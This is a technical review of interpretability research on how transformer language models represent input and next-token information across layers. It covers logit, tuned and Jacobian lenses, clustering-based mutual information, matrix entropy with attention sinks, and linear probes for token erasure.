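In 2021, nostalgebraist found that the logit lens extracted little from GPT-Neo, an open family of models similar to GPT-3. Passing the state through the model's last layer before unembedding helped only partly. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that even with this extra layer, the readings from the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo made no sense before layer 21. In the multilingual model BLOOM and the smallest version of Meta's OPT, the top-scoring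 token was often the input token in more than half the layers. So the observation that only the input looks like the input does not hold for all language models.

Belrose and colleagues also found that the logit lens systematically favours some tokens. They averaged its probabilities over a large sample of text and compared the result with the average of the model's final outputs. For most layers of the same GPT-Neo model, the KL divergence between the two averages was 4 to 5 bits. On the same measure, the final outputs of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by 0.0068 bits.

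"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" identifies two reasons the logit lens can be unreliable. First, the logit lens replaces all later updates with zero, but the average of those updates may be far from zero, and the model may rely on it as a constant correction. Second, how a model represents features changes from layer to layer. In the largest Pythia model, for example, one early layer introduces two dimensions with values so large that they dominate the variation in the hidden states.

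The tuned lens corrects for both with a small trained map for each layer:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A·h + b)

The matrix A changes the coordinates of the state, and the vector b supplies the missing constant. A state of 1,600 numbers needs a 1,600 × 1,600 matrix. The language model itself stays fixed. Training starts from a map that leaves the state unchanged and adjusts A and b to minimize the average of

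KL(final output ‖ TunedLens(h))

over about 65 million tokens. The target is the model's own final output, not the token that actually comes next in the text. Belrose and colleagues chose this target so that the lens would have no incentive to learn things about language that the model had not learned.

The tuned lens gave sensible readings where the logit lens had failed. Its bias and perplexity were both much lower. Perplexity measures prediction error and equals 2 to the power of the loss in bits. It fell from layer to layer as the readings approached the final output. A map trained for one layer also usually worked on nearby layers with only modestly worse results, which suggests that the coordinates change gradually between layers.

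But later readings are not always more accurate. Belrose and colleagues gave BLOOM and GPT-Neo models classification questions preceded by worked examples with wrong answers. The tuned lens was most accurate at a fairly early layer, and its accuracy fell to chance by the final layer. Although the lens was trained only to match the model's final output, its early readings were more accurate than that output. An early reading is therefore not always just a less precise version of the final prediction.

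### What a trained lens can show

A tuned lens always outputs a distribution over the next token because it is trained to. Getting a guess from a middle layer therefore doesn't show that the model stored a guess there.

In the toy language from the first section, suppose that the state at "dogs" contains one number that is +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, in a direction that the unembedding ignores. The logit lens would show no preference for "sleep" over "sleeps". A tuned lens could learn to map +1 to "sleep" and −1 to "sleeps", and would then predict the verb perfectly. But the state would encode whether the subject is plural, and the lens would turn that into a prediction. The same thing can happen before the first layer, where a trained map from the vector for "dogs" can learn which words tend to follow "dogs" even though the model hasn't computed anything yet.

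Because the tuned lens is trained to match the model's own output, it can't learn facts that the model hasn't learned, though it can still perform a step at an early layer that the model performs later. In the terms of the first section, the lens measures how much usable information about the model's output an affine map (multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant) can extract from a layer.

Belrose and colleagues checked whether the lens and the model depend on the same features. They searched for the directions in a token state whose removal most changed the lens's output. To remove a direction, they replaced the value along it with its average over the data. They then removed the same directions from the model's own states and measured the change in its final output. At layer 18 of the 410-million-parameter Pythia, the two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had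 a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. Removing directions that had little effect on the lens still changed the model's output somewhat.

They also tested whether the lens's reading and the model's final output change in the same way. In the smallest Pythia they examined, they replaced a state's values along its ten most influential directions with values from another text, then compared the resulting changes in the reading and the output. The two changes agreed more in later layers, and somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

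These are good reasons to think that the tuned lens reads features that the model uses. But the number for plural would also pass both tests, because removing it would change the outputs of the lens and the model in the same direction. So the tests do not distinguish a stored guess from a fact about the input that later layers turn into a guess.

More direct evidence that layers refine a prediction comes from the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia. For each intermediate state, Belrose and colleagues computed the direction that would reduce the loss fastest if the model unembedded the state at that layer. In every layer, the actual update pointed at least slightly in that direction 95% of the time or more. This agreement was far greater than chance, but the cosine between the two never exceeded 0.05, so at most 0.25% (the square of the cosine) of an update's squared length lay along that direction.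 The rest may prepare for later layers, serve other positions or do something else.

When they deleted one layer at a time from the same model, the loss barely increased for any layer except the first, whose removal did serious harm. Neighbouring layers must therefore use similar formats, since each can use a state that skipped the layer before it. The first of the 32 layers does something essential that the others cannot replace, as we would expect from nostalgebraist's account, but the experiment does not show that it converts the input into a guess.

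### Early guesses that are only frequent words

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) examined which tokens appear as guesses in the early layers. They cut off Wikipedia passages at random points and gave them to four models, including the largest GPT-2 and the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia. They then sorted each layer's top guess by how common the token is.

In Pythia, more than 75% of the tuned lens's top guesses after the first layer were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about 33% at the output. The model replaced about 80% of those early frequent-token guesses before the final layer. Early guesses outside the thousand most frequent tokens were almost always replaced too. Gupta and colleagues call this "guess, then refine" and argue that the model starts with common words because it has little context, then replaces them as it gathers more.

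The logit lens gives the opposite result for the same models. Its top guesses in the early layers mostly fall outside the thousand most frequent tokens. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens failing to decode early states, since a nearly arbitrary guess will usually be one of the tens of thousands of rarer tokens.

But the tuned lens would also favor common words if a state contained no usable information about the next token. In that case, the lens would minimize its training loss by always outputting the average of the model's final outputs, and its top token would always be a very common one such as "the". That guess would come from the lens's training, even if the model had made no guess.

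Gupta and colleagues tested the lens for bias in several ways. They found that the average probability it gives to each token matches the average at the final layer, so it does not inflate the probability of common tokens overall. They also argued that a bias from training should appear at every layer, whereas common words dominate only the early ones. Neither point rules out the explanation above, because a lens with no information would also match the average exactly, and a lens would fall back on the average only in layers where it gets little information.

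Their retraining experiment is better evidence. They reduced the weight of "the" in the lens's training loss by a factor of 1,000, which removed most of the incentive to predict it. In Pythia's early layers, "the" remained the second most common top guess. This suggests that something in the early states does favour common words. But the test covered only one word, and early guesses at frequent words are still weak evidence that the model represents a prediction suited to the context.

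The same problem affects one of their findings on depth. Determiners such as "the" first reach the top of the ranking around layer 5 on average, in both Pythia and Meta's Llama 3, while nouns, verbs and adjectives do so closer to layer 20. If the lens already favours "the" without any context, it will be right in early layers whenever the answer is "the", without the model having to compute anything.

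The results on factual answers avoid this problem, because names are rarely among the most frequent tokens. When Pythia recalled a three-token answer correctly, the first token became the top guess around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Later tokens can be easier to predict, as "City" is after "New York". The model seems to arrive at some predictions in much earlier layers than others.

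Gupta and colleagues also ran an experiment that does not depend on a lens. They took the state at the last position of a prompt asking whether a text was positive or negative, and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice question. The model still answered A, B, C or D when they did this in early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in later ones. The early state had therefore not yet fixed even the type of answer, and the layers above could still build the right one from the rest of the prompt. The tuned lens predicted roughly where the change would occur for three of the four models, but not for Llama 3.

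### Predictions that the unembedding cannot yet read

In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) found a similar gap between lenses in newer models. They used the tuned-lens formula to train what they call representation lenses on eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They measured how often a layer's top guess matched the model's final top token.

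The paper reports that the trained lens was right at about 20% of positions after the first layer in two 32-billion-parameter models, but gives 28% to 33% elsewhere, so the exact figure is unclear. Either way, the trained lens did far better than the logit lens, which was right at about 1% of positions in the early layers. In the middle layers, the trained lens rose to about 56%. The logit lens reached only 3% to 10% there, and 30% to 50% only in the last part of the network.

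Lombardo and colleagues interpret this as a set of candidate tokens that the model stores from the start in superposition, meaning in overlapping directions that the unembedding cannot separate. Their numbers could also arise because the current token often gives a lot of information about the next one, which a trained map can use even if the model has stored no candidates. A lens that always guessed "the" would be right far less than 20% of the time, since "the" makes up only about 4% to 5% of the text in the data of Gupta and colleagues. Gupta and colleagues found that a similar share of early top guesses, 20% to 40%, survived to the output, and that most of the early guesses were common words.

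To track where in the state the predictive information lies, Lombardo and colleagues also found the directions in which the trained map makes its strongest corrections at each layer, and measured how similar these directions were in neighbouring layers. The similarity rises over roughly the first 20% of the layers, stays high for the next 59%, and falls over the last 21%. In deeper models, nearly all of the extra layers are in the middle stretch. Each update there is almost at right angles to the existing state, so layers mostly add to what is already present rather than overwrite it.

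In the last layers, the updates grow up to ten times larger and concentrate on fewer directions, and the prediction becomes readable with the model's own unembedding only at that point. This fits poorly with the original form of predictive space, in which intermediate states already look like outputs. It fits better with the weaker idea that the model accumulates the information needed for a prediction in other coordinates and converts it late. The study only measured correlations and did not test what the model does with the directions it found.

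### Words that are neither the input nor the next token

In the lenses above, every reading is a guess about the next token. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) uses a different method, the Jacobian lens, which identifies the words that a state would, on average, make the model more likely to produce at the current position or any later one.

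To compute it, they make use of derivatives. A small change to the token state at position t in some layer changes the final states at position t and at later positions t′. The Jacobian is the matrix of these effects. For each layer, they average it over positions and over a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t

JacobianLens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J·h))

The norm is again the model's own final rescaling. If J leaves every state unchanged, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. Unlike the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens is not trained to imitate the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues report that when a prompt requires an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to show the answer instead of that step. A map that performs a later step early, as in the "dogs" example, would behave this way. The same researchers found even the logit lens more useful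 than the tuned lens for inspecting such steps.

In one demonstration, Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a painting hanging crookedly on a wall after being told to work out 3² − 2 in its head at the same time. At the token "ook" in "crookedly", the Jacobian lens gave "arithmetic" and "math" in relatively early layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the final layers, it gave "edly", the token the model was about to write. "Nine" appears in neither the prompt nor the output, and it is neither a copy of the input nor a guess about the next token.

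Gurnee and colleagues number the layers by depth from 0 to 100. The readings are mostly noise up to a depth of about 38. From there to about 92, they show abstract content that often persists across several positions. Throughout the early layers, the top readings almost never include the model's next token. The match rate rises slowly through the middle layers and jumps only in the last few. By contrast, Lombardo and colleagues obtained a match rate of 20% or more after one layer, but they used a trained map, and the models also differ.

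Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the early noise could be a failure of their lens, so they also tested the boundary without it. They replaced the embedding of a country name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In early layers, the state changed smoothly with the mixture. From about layer 38 onwards, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them. Something does seem to change at that depth, but earlier layers could still contain predictions or other content that words could describe.

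The words in the readings also influence what the model says. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby" made it answer "rugby". Across categories, such swaps brought the new item into the model's top five candidates in 88% of trials.

The J-space is the part of a state that a small number of these word directions can make up. About 25 directions are active at a time in the middle layers, and together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the states, so most of what a token state contains lies outside the J-space. When the researchers removed the most active directions, accuracy on questions that need several reasoning steps fell to near zero under the strongest form of removal. Predictions at most positions in ordinary text changed much less.

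In another test, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model two questions about a passage that led up to an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model gave an adjective, so it had used the grammatical property, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the lens's readings. That word entered the J-space only when they asked for the next word's part of speech. A good deal of ordinary next-token prediction thus seems to rely on information that the model does not hold as words, either as guesses about the next token or as names for what it has worked out.

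## Measuring how much each layer keeps of the input and the output

A lens expresses a token state as scores over the vocabulary, so it can miss information that the model stores in another format. Statistical measures compare the states directly with one another. If the states for "dogs" lie close together and apart from the states for "cats", the layer separates the two words, even if the unembedding maps both to meaningless scores.

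Voita and colleagues measured this in 2019, the year before nostalgebraist published the logit lens. They found that token states lose information about the input and gain information about the output. This seems to directly support the compression description, though how strongly depends on what their measure can detect.

### One architecture, three training tasks

Voita and colleagues trained a small transformer separately on each of three tasks, using the same text and the same initial weights. The transformer had six layers, each producing a state of 512 numbers for every token. The language model predicted each next token from the tokens before it. The masked model predicted the original form of selected tokens, most of which had been replaced with a blank or a random token. For translation, an encoder read an English sentence and passed its top-layer states to a decoder, which wrote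 the German version. Voita and colleagues analysed only the encoder.

The main models learned from 5.8 million English-German sentence pairs, though the language model used only the English sentences. The findings also held for 2.5 to 38 million English-French pairs and for other random initial weights.

To estimate mutual information, earlier researchers had divided the range of each neuron's activation into bins, in networks with at most 12 neurons per layer. With 512 neurons, the number of possible combinations is far too large. Voita and colleagues instead collected the states of 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens at each layer. They sorted these states into 10,000 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each state to the cluster with the nearest centre. They then replaced each state with the number of its cluster and counted how often each token appeared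 in each cluster:

I(cluster; token) = H(token) − H(token | cluster)

If each cluster contains only one token, the cluster number identifies the token and the last term is zero. The estimate is then at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, and somewhat lower in practice because some tokens are more common than others.

### What each model kept

In the language model, the estimated information about the input token fell steadily from the bottom layer to the top. In the translation encoder it also fell, but much less. In the masked model it fell through the lower layers and recovered in the top two. For this test, the masked model read complete sentences, so the token at each position was both the input and the correct output.

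The differences fit the tasks. A translation decoder depends on the identity of the English words it is translating, so the encoder has to keep that information. A language model's top-layer state only has to predict the next token, but it can still keep the current token in directions that the unembedding ignores. *Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita's informal account of the study, therefore goes too far in concluding that the model is forced to forget the current token.

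Voita and colleagues then measured how much information each layer held about the input token and the output token. For the language model, the output was the token that came next in the text rather than the model's prediction. For the masked model, they used only positions where a random token had replaced the original, so that input and output differed. In both models, information about the input fell from layer to layer while information about the output rose. The encoder has no output curve because it does not predict a token at each position.

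These curves show that the states gradually lose information about the input and gain information about the output. Like the tuned lens, they do not show whether the states contain a prediction or only facts about the input that lead to one.

### Checks with neighbours and grammatical tags

Voita and colleagues acknowledge that mutual information is hard to estimate from a finite sample of high-dimensional vectors, so they checked the result by looking at which states lie closest to each other. They picked 100 words at random from the 5,000 most frequent and took the states for 1,000 occurrences of each. To each set they added 9,000 states from the ten words with the most similar embeddings, which for "is" include "are", "was" and "were". They then measured what share of a state's nearest neighbours came from the same word.

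The resulting curves closely resembled the first set. States for "is", "are", "was" and "were" mixed more and more in the higher layers of the language model, mixed less in the translation encoder, and separated again in the masked model.

The same method can test other properties. In the language model, neighbouring states became less likely to share a previous token and more likely to share a next token at higher layers. They also came from increasingly different positions in their sentences. The translation encoder kept position much better, and its top-layer states were still visibly ordered by position.

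Grammatical tags give more detail. In combinatory categorial grammar, a word's tag lists what the word combines with on each side. The tag for "chases" in "the dog chases cats" specifies one noun phrase on the left and one on the right. Voita and colleagues split each tag into its left and right halves, which describe the text before and after the word.

In the language model, neighbouring states first became more likely to agree on the left half of the tag, then less likely, while their agreement on the right half grew. The state at a position therefore seems to gain information about the sentence so far and then lose it, as in the example of the four contexts.

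Voita and colleagues also measured how strongly tokens affect one another, by preventing the other positions from attending to a chosen token in one layer. In every layer of the language model, rare tokens affected the others far more than frequent tokens did. This fits nostalgebraist's guess that early layers preserve rare tokens for later use. But the extreme influence of rare tokens disappeared when Voita and colleagues replaced 10% of the input tokens with random ones during training, so their influence may partly reflect overfitting.

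### What clustering can miss

The cluster number is computed from the state, so by the data processing inequality it cannot contain more information about the token than the state does. Apart from sampling error, the estimate is therefore a lower bound on the information in the state, and it can fall even if the true amount does not.

In the toy language, suppose the state for a subject has two numbers. The first is +5 for a plural and −5 for a singular, and the second is +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat. The state identifies all four words, which takes 2 bits. K-means with two clusters would separate plurals from singulars, because that difference is larger, and the cluster number would contain only 1 bit. A probe could still read the species perfectly from the state.

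Voita and colleagues used k-means to sort the states into 10,000 clusters, so their estimate of the information a state keeps about its token cannot exceed log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. Before the first layer, a state contains only the token and its position, so the clusters can mostly separate states by token. In higher layers, the states also differ in context and in what is likely to come next. If those differences outweigh the differences between tokens, k-means will divide the states by context, and the estimate will fall even if every state still identifies its token exactly.

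The nearest-neighbour check has the same weakness, because it also depends on distance. The nearest neighbour of a state for "is" may be a state for "was" in a similar sentence, even if a small difference between the two states is still enough to tell the words apart. The check makes it unlikely that the curves are an artefact of k-means, but it does not show that the information is gone.

The same problem affects the recovery of token identity in the masked model. Voita and colleagues infer that the top layers regain this information from other positions. But if the estimate fell only because contextual differences grew, the information could have stayed at the original position throughout, and the top layers would only need to amplify it.

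The curves do show that the training task changes which differences dominate a state, since the three models had the same architecture, text and initial weights but different curves. Zhang and Bowman (2018), cited by Voita and colleagues, also found that untrained recurrent networks identify input words better than trained ones. Training seems to make the current word less prominent when the task does not require it.

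### Gradual loss and the jump in GPT-2

The steady decline seems to conflict with the logit lens result that GPT-2's input largely disappeared after one layer. The two results differ in measure, depth and model size, and any of these differences might explain the conflict.

The difference in measure alone can explain it. The logit lens depends on a state's direction relative to the unembedding vector for the input token, while K-means depends only on distances between states. If the first layer rotated all states in the same way, the input could disappear from the lens at once, but the distances, and therefore the clusters, would stay the same. A sudden change of format in the first layer, followed by a gradual loss of the input's prominence, would produce both results. The change of format would also explain why the input token's rank, which does not depend on KL divergence, drops quickly.

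The difference in depth between the two models does not explain their different results well. GPT-2 has 48 layers and Voita's model has six, so if both spread the same process over their full depth, each layer of the small model corresponds to eight layers of GPT-2. A change that GPT-2 completes in its first layer should then appear in the small model as a steep drop in the first layer, followed by a nearly flat curve. The same curve should appear if the two models match layer by layer from the bottom. Voita and colleagues instead found a decline that continued to the top.

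Model size is harder to rule out. Voita's six layers contain about 19 million weights, while the largest GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion parameters. A wider state has more room to keep the input in directions that the unembedding ignores. Applying the lens and the clustering to the same model would test this directly. Without such a test, the difference in measure is the best explanation, because it is sufficient and doesn't require the models to process text differently.

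### Matrix-based entropy

More recent studies of larger models often measure the geometry of the states without relating them to particular tokens. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) used matrix-based entropy, which describes how evenly a set of vectors spreads over different directions.

To compute it for one text, let Z be the layer state written as a matrix, with one row for each token state. The matrix K = ZZᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of rows. Its eigenvalues give the amount of squared length that the rows have along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives fractions p₁, p₂ and so on, which go into the usual entropy formula:

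S = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The entropy is zero if all the states lie along one line and 2 bits if they spread evenly over four perpendicular directions. Skean and colleagues call this prompt entropy when the rows are the token states of one text. For dataset entropy, they average the token states of each text and use one average per row.

In Pythia, prompt entropy drops sharply in the middle layers and then recovers, a pattern that researchers call a compression valley. The valley deepened during training and was more pronounced in larger models, across sizes from 14 million to 1 billion parameters. BERT's entropy stayed high throughout, and Mamba, which uses recurrence instead of attention, had a flatter curve than Pythia. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) reports the same valley in two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, with entropy peaks around layers 27 and 28.

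Skean and colleagues interpret the valley as an information bottleneck, in which the middle layers discard irrelevant detail. They also compared layers on 32 tasks that use a model's states to classify, group or rank texts. In almost all of them, the best layer came before the last, often near the middle. The average improvement over the last layer was between 2% and 16%.

They attribute the valley to autoregressive training. Besides the contrast between Pythia and BERT, they found a valley in AIM, a transformer that predicts an image patch by patch, but not in four image transformers trained in other ways.

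One of their measurements points to a different cause. They computed the entropy of each block's output and of the residual stream after the model added that output to it. The block outputs were only mildly compressed, while the sharp drop in entropy appeared in the residual stream, so something that accumulates there must be responsible.

### Attention sinks and the oversized first token

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) traced the valley to a single token. In many language models, a large share of attention heads give most of their weight to the first token, usually a marker that begins every text. Such a token is called an attention sink. Its state often contains massive activations, a few numbers thousands of times larger than normal.

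The researchers measured six models, including Pythia, Llama 3 and Qwen2, on 7,500 mathematics problems. Entropy collapsed and attention sinks appeared in the layer where the length of the first token's state jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Changes in length and changes in entropy had an average correlation of −0.9. The jump occurred at the same layer for every text, which was layer 5 in the 410-million-parameter Pythia.

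A short proof shows why one long state must lower the entropy. Let M be the squared length of the first token's state and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The largest eigenvalue of K is the most squared length that the rows have along any single direction. Along the direction of the first state, that state contributes M, and the others contribute αR, where α is between 0 and 1 and depends on how closely they align with it. The largest eigenvalue is therefore at least M + αR, and its share of the total is

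p₁ ≥ (M + αR) / (M + R)

If the first state is 1,000 times as long as each of 1,000 others, M is 1,000 times R. At least 99.9% of the total lies in one direction, whatever the other tokens are, and the entropy is close to zero. The entropy limit that follows from this inequality almost exactly matched the measured values in the middle layers of the smaller Pythia.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues confirmed by intervention that the long state causes the valley. In Llama 3 8B, they removed the first layer's feed-forward output at the first token only. That token's state then stayed at most twice as long as the others. Entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared. In models where the long state develops in several stages, they had to remove every stage to eliminate the valley. In some models, the sinks remained after the valley disappeared.

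*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains why the entropy recovers. In Qwen3 8B, which has 72 attention and feed-forward blocks, the 14th block adds the massive activations to the residual stream, and the 70th and 72nd add nearly the same values with the opposite sign. The values persist in between because the intervening blocks add comparatively little to them. This also explains why Skean and colleagues found the sharp drop in the stream and not in the output of each block.

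Sun and colleagues found that massive activations depend on the model's normalization. GPT-style models usually rescale the input to each block but not the stream itself, so extreme values can persist there. The original BERT rescales the stream after every block, which prevents one state from becoming thousands of times longer than the rest. The contrast between Pythia and BERT may therefore come from normalization instead of the training task. The image models are better evidence for the role of autoregressive training, since the standard vision transformer also normalizes before each block but has no valley.

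### Whether low entropy means lost input

Skean and colleagues connect entropy to information about the input through the inequality I(X;Z) ≤ H(Z), which means that a representation cannot contain more information about the input than its own entropy. However, their proof uses Shannon entropy for H(Z), and they describe the matrix-based version only as "analogous". A small example shows that the inequality fails if matrix-based entropy replaces Shannon entropy.

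Suppose that a layer turns four equally likely inputs into four states:

| The four states | Matrix-based entropy, in bits | Information about the input, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular and equally long | 2 | 2 |
| Perpendicular, one 10 times as long as the rest | 0.24 | 2 |
| Perpendicular, one 100 times as long as the rest | 0.004 | 2 |
| A shared vector of length 10, plus a different perpendicular vector of length 1 for each | 0.07 | 2 |
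| Identical | 0 | 0 |

The first four rows contain the same information because every input still has its own state. Information is lost only in the last row. Lengthening one state or adding a shared vector lowers the matrix-based entropy, but both changes are reversible, so they leave mutual information unchanged.

In a real model, the long state may contain no information about the text. Attention at the first position can use only that position, so if every text starts with the same marker, the state there is identical for every text. Most of what the entropy measures in the valley is then a constant, and only the small remainder distinguishes one text from another.

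The Llama models rescale every token state to the same length before each block, so the blocks do not operate on these lengths either. For the second and third rows of the table, this rescaling would restore the entropy to 2 bits. A long first state dominates a measurement taken on the stream, but it does not overwhelm the other tokens in the computation.

If prediction required the valley as a bottleneck, removing the valley's cause should make the model worse. Sun and colleagues report that they could suppress massive activations without harming language modelling, and that a different normalization removed them while preserving the attention sinks. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes versions of GPT-2 without its usual normalization, in which the first token's state keeps a moderate length in all layers. Neither result includes matrix-based entropy measurements,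 but both suggest that a language model can work without the long state that produces the valley.

Probes can also extract plenty of information from layers inside the valley. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each layer's states to answer multiple-choice questions or judge whether a sentence was positive. Accuracy was highest between 25% and 75% of the way through the model, where entropy was lowest. Logit lens predictions, by contrast, generally improved little until about halfway through. The middle layers therefore contain information that a linear classifier can extract but that the unembedding cannot yet turn into good predictions.

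Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still regard the middle layers as a compression phase, in which a few dominant directions preserve the general context and redundant detail is lost. They argue that this is why these layers work well for classification. But the low entropy is weak evidence for that claim, since it comes almost entirely from the first token. The middle layers could instead work well for classification because the model has finished gathering context and has not yet specialized in predicting the next token.

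The attention sinks may even help each token's state keep information about its own token, by reducing how much information from other positions gets mixed in and obscures it. When a head gives most of its weight to the first token, whose value vector is close to zero, it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that attention becomes much less spread out once the sinks form, and they interpret this as a halt to the mixing of information between positions.

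The same caution applies to other comparisons by Skean and colleagues. Qwen2.5-Math, a version of Qwen2.5 trained further on mathematics and step-by-step reasoning, had higher prompt entropy than the original, which they take as a sign that it keeps more context. A shorter first state or more evenly spread token states could also explain the increase. In another test, they replaced some tokens of a text with copies of others, and entropy in the middle layers fell. Such a text has less variety to begin with, so the lower entropy does not show that the layers discarded anything.

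Besides the oversized first token, there is probably another geometric change in these layers. *OrthoRank* (2025) compares the directions of token states after rescaling them to remove differences in length. In Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, the sink token's direction barely changed after the sink appeared, while the other tokens' directions moved closer to it with each layer. This resembles the fourth row of the table, where the states share a large component that rescaling does not remove. The change could make the states harder to tell apart, but high similarity does not establish that it has. The vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, yet the sign of the second number still separates them.

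## Testing whether the input tokens can still be read

When two tokens differ only in a small part of their states, measures based on distance can miss the difference. A probe, which is a classifier trained to predict the token from the state, can find it because the probe learns which differences matter. To test whether the state after layer 5 still identifies its own token, a researcher runs the model on a large sample of text and saves each of these states with the token at that position. The researcher then trains the probe on these pairs, keeping the language model fixed, and measures the probe's accuracy on new text.

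The usual classifier is linear:

scores = W·h + b

Here h is the token state, W has one row for each vocabulary entry, and b adds a constant to each score. The probe predicts the token with the highest score. A tuned lens also applies a trained linear map to the state, but it is trained to match the model's output, while this probe is trained to identify an input token. Separate probes can be trained to identify the previous token or the one before that.

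If the probe works on new text, the state contains information about the token in a form that weighted sums can extract. A probe for an earlier token can also succeed by guessing, because some tokens are easy to predict from their neighbours. For example, before the first layer, the state at "Angeles" contains no information from the previous position, yet a probe could learn to predict "Los". Only accuracy above this guessing baseline shows that attention has brought information from the earlier position.

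Failure shows less, because the probe may be too simple for the encoding or may have had too few examples to learn it.

### Usable information

Xu and colleagues give a definition of usable information that makes these limits precise. Let V be a family of readers, such as all linear probes. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average loss, in bits, that a reader in V can reach when it predicts Y from X. H_V(Y|∅) is the lowest loss that a reader in V can reach without seeing X. The usable information is the difference:

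I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible reader, the usable information equals ordinary mutual information. For a token probe, X is the state and Y is the token. Without the state, a linear probe can match the frequency of each token using only its bias terms, so its loss is H(Y). With the state, its loss cannot be lower than H(Y|X), the uncertainty that remains for an ideal reader. The usable information is therefore at most the mutual information. A successful probe gives a lower bound on the information the state contains about the token, but a failed probe gives no upper bound.

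Suppose a state in the toy language contains two numbers, each +1 or −1, and the subject is plural when they have the same sign. If all four combinations are equally common, the state has 1 bit of mutual information with the subject's number. But no weighted sum of the two numbers separates (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) from the other two combinations, so a linear probe does no better than chance, and the usable information is 0 bits. If the next layer multiplies the two numbers and writes the product into the state, a linear probe can read the answer. The usable information rises to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays at 1 bit.

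*Data Checklist* (2024) gives a familiar example of such a rise. A classifier learns more easily from embeddings than from raw word sequences, even though the embeddings contain no new information.

A layer can also lower usable information without losing any information about the input. Suppose it replaces two numbers a and b, where b is either 1 or −1, with ab and b. A linear probe can no longer read a, but multiplying ab by b recovers it, since b² = 1. Probe accuracy can therefore fall even when the layer still holds all the information about the input.

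Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. For readers of limited complexity, Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. But a linear probe that maps states of 4,096 numbers to a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 131 million weights, so a probe trained on a modest sample may perform much worse than the best linear reader.

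### Token erasure in two Llama models

*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) uses linear probes to study words and names that consist of several tokens. The tokenizer of Llama 2 7B splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means "north" or "east", so the model has to combine them before it can use the word's meaning. Earlier studies had found that facts about a name collect at its last token. The researchers therefore tested whether the state there also records the earlier tokens, for example whether the state at "Wars" encodes the "Star" before it.

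They trained probes at every layer of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, which have vocabularies of about 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Each probe predicted the current token, one of the three tokens before it, or the next one. The training data were 428,000 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text. The first test used factual prompts, such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica", keeping only those that the model completed correctly, which left 5,063 for Llama 2 and 5,495 for Llama 3.

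At the last token of the subject's name, accuracy for the current token and the tokens before it fell sharply in the early layers. It did not fall this way at other tokens in the prompts. Accuracy dropped in the same way in both models on Wikipedia text, at the last tokens of names and of ordinary words that the tokenizer splits. The test on words used about 80,000 examples for Llama 2 and 92,000 for Llama 3.

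When a subject was a single token, the probes could still read the token before it almost 100% of the time, but accuracy for the previous token dropped when a subject had two or three tokens. The effect therefore seems to depend on whether the earlier token belongs to the same name. The paper says in one place that there was no decline at the first and middle tokens of a name, and in another that the decline there was less drastic.

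Feucht and colleagues also checked whether the probes had seen too few names in training. Token sequences from names and from other text appeared in the training data at similar rates, and the median test sequence of either kind never appeared there. The effect remained after they removed the few common sequences from the other text.

On ordinary Pile text, the linear probe's accuracy for current and previous tokens fell gradually with depth, while its accuracy for the next token rose. These curves resemble the ones Voita and colleagues obtained by clustering. A linear probe can also use small differences, so larger differences hiding smaller ones do not fully explain the decline in Llama.

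### A vocabulary read from the drop

Feucht and colleagues turned the drop into an erasure score, which is meant to be high for sequences that the model treats as one unit. For a sequence of n tokens, they apply the probes for the two preceding tokens at each position and the probe for the current token at the last position, which gives 2n + 1 readings. For each reading, they take the probability that the probe gives the correct token after layer 1 and subtract the probability it gives that token after layer 9. A drop raises the score if the token belongs to the sequence and lowers it if the token comes before the sequence. The score is the total divided by 2n + 1.

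If "northeastern" follows "in the", its nine readings are:

| State at | Tokens whose drop raises the score | Tokens whose drop lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| n | none | in, the |
| ort | n | the |
| he | n, ort | none |
| astern | ort, he, astern | none |

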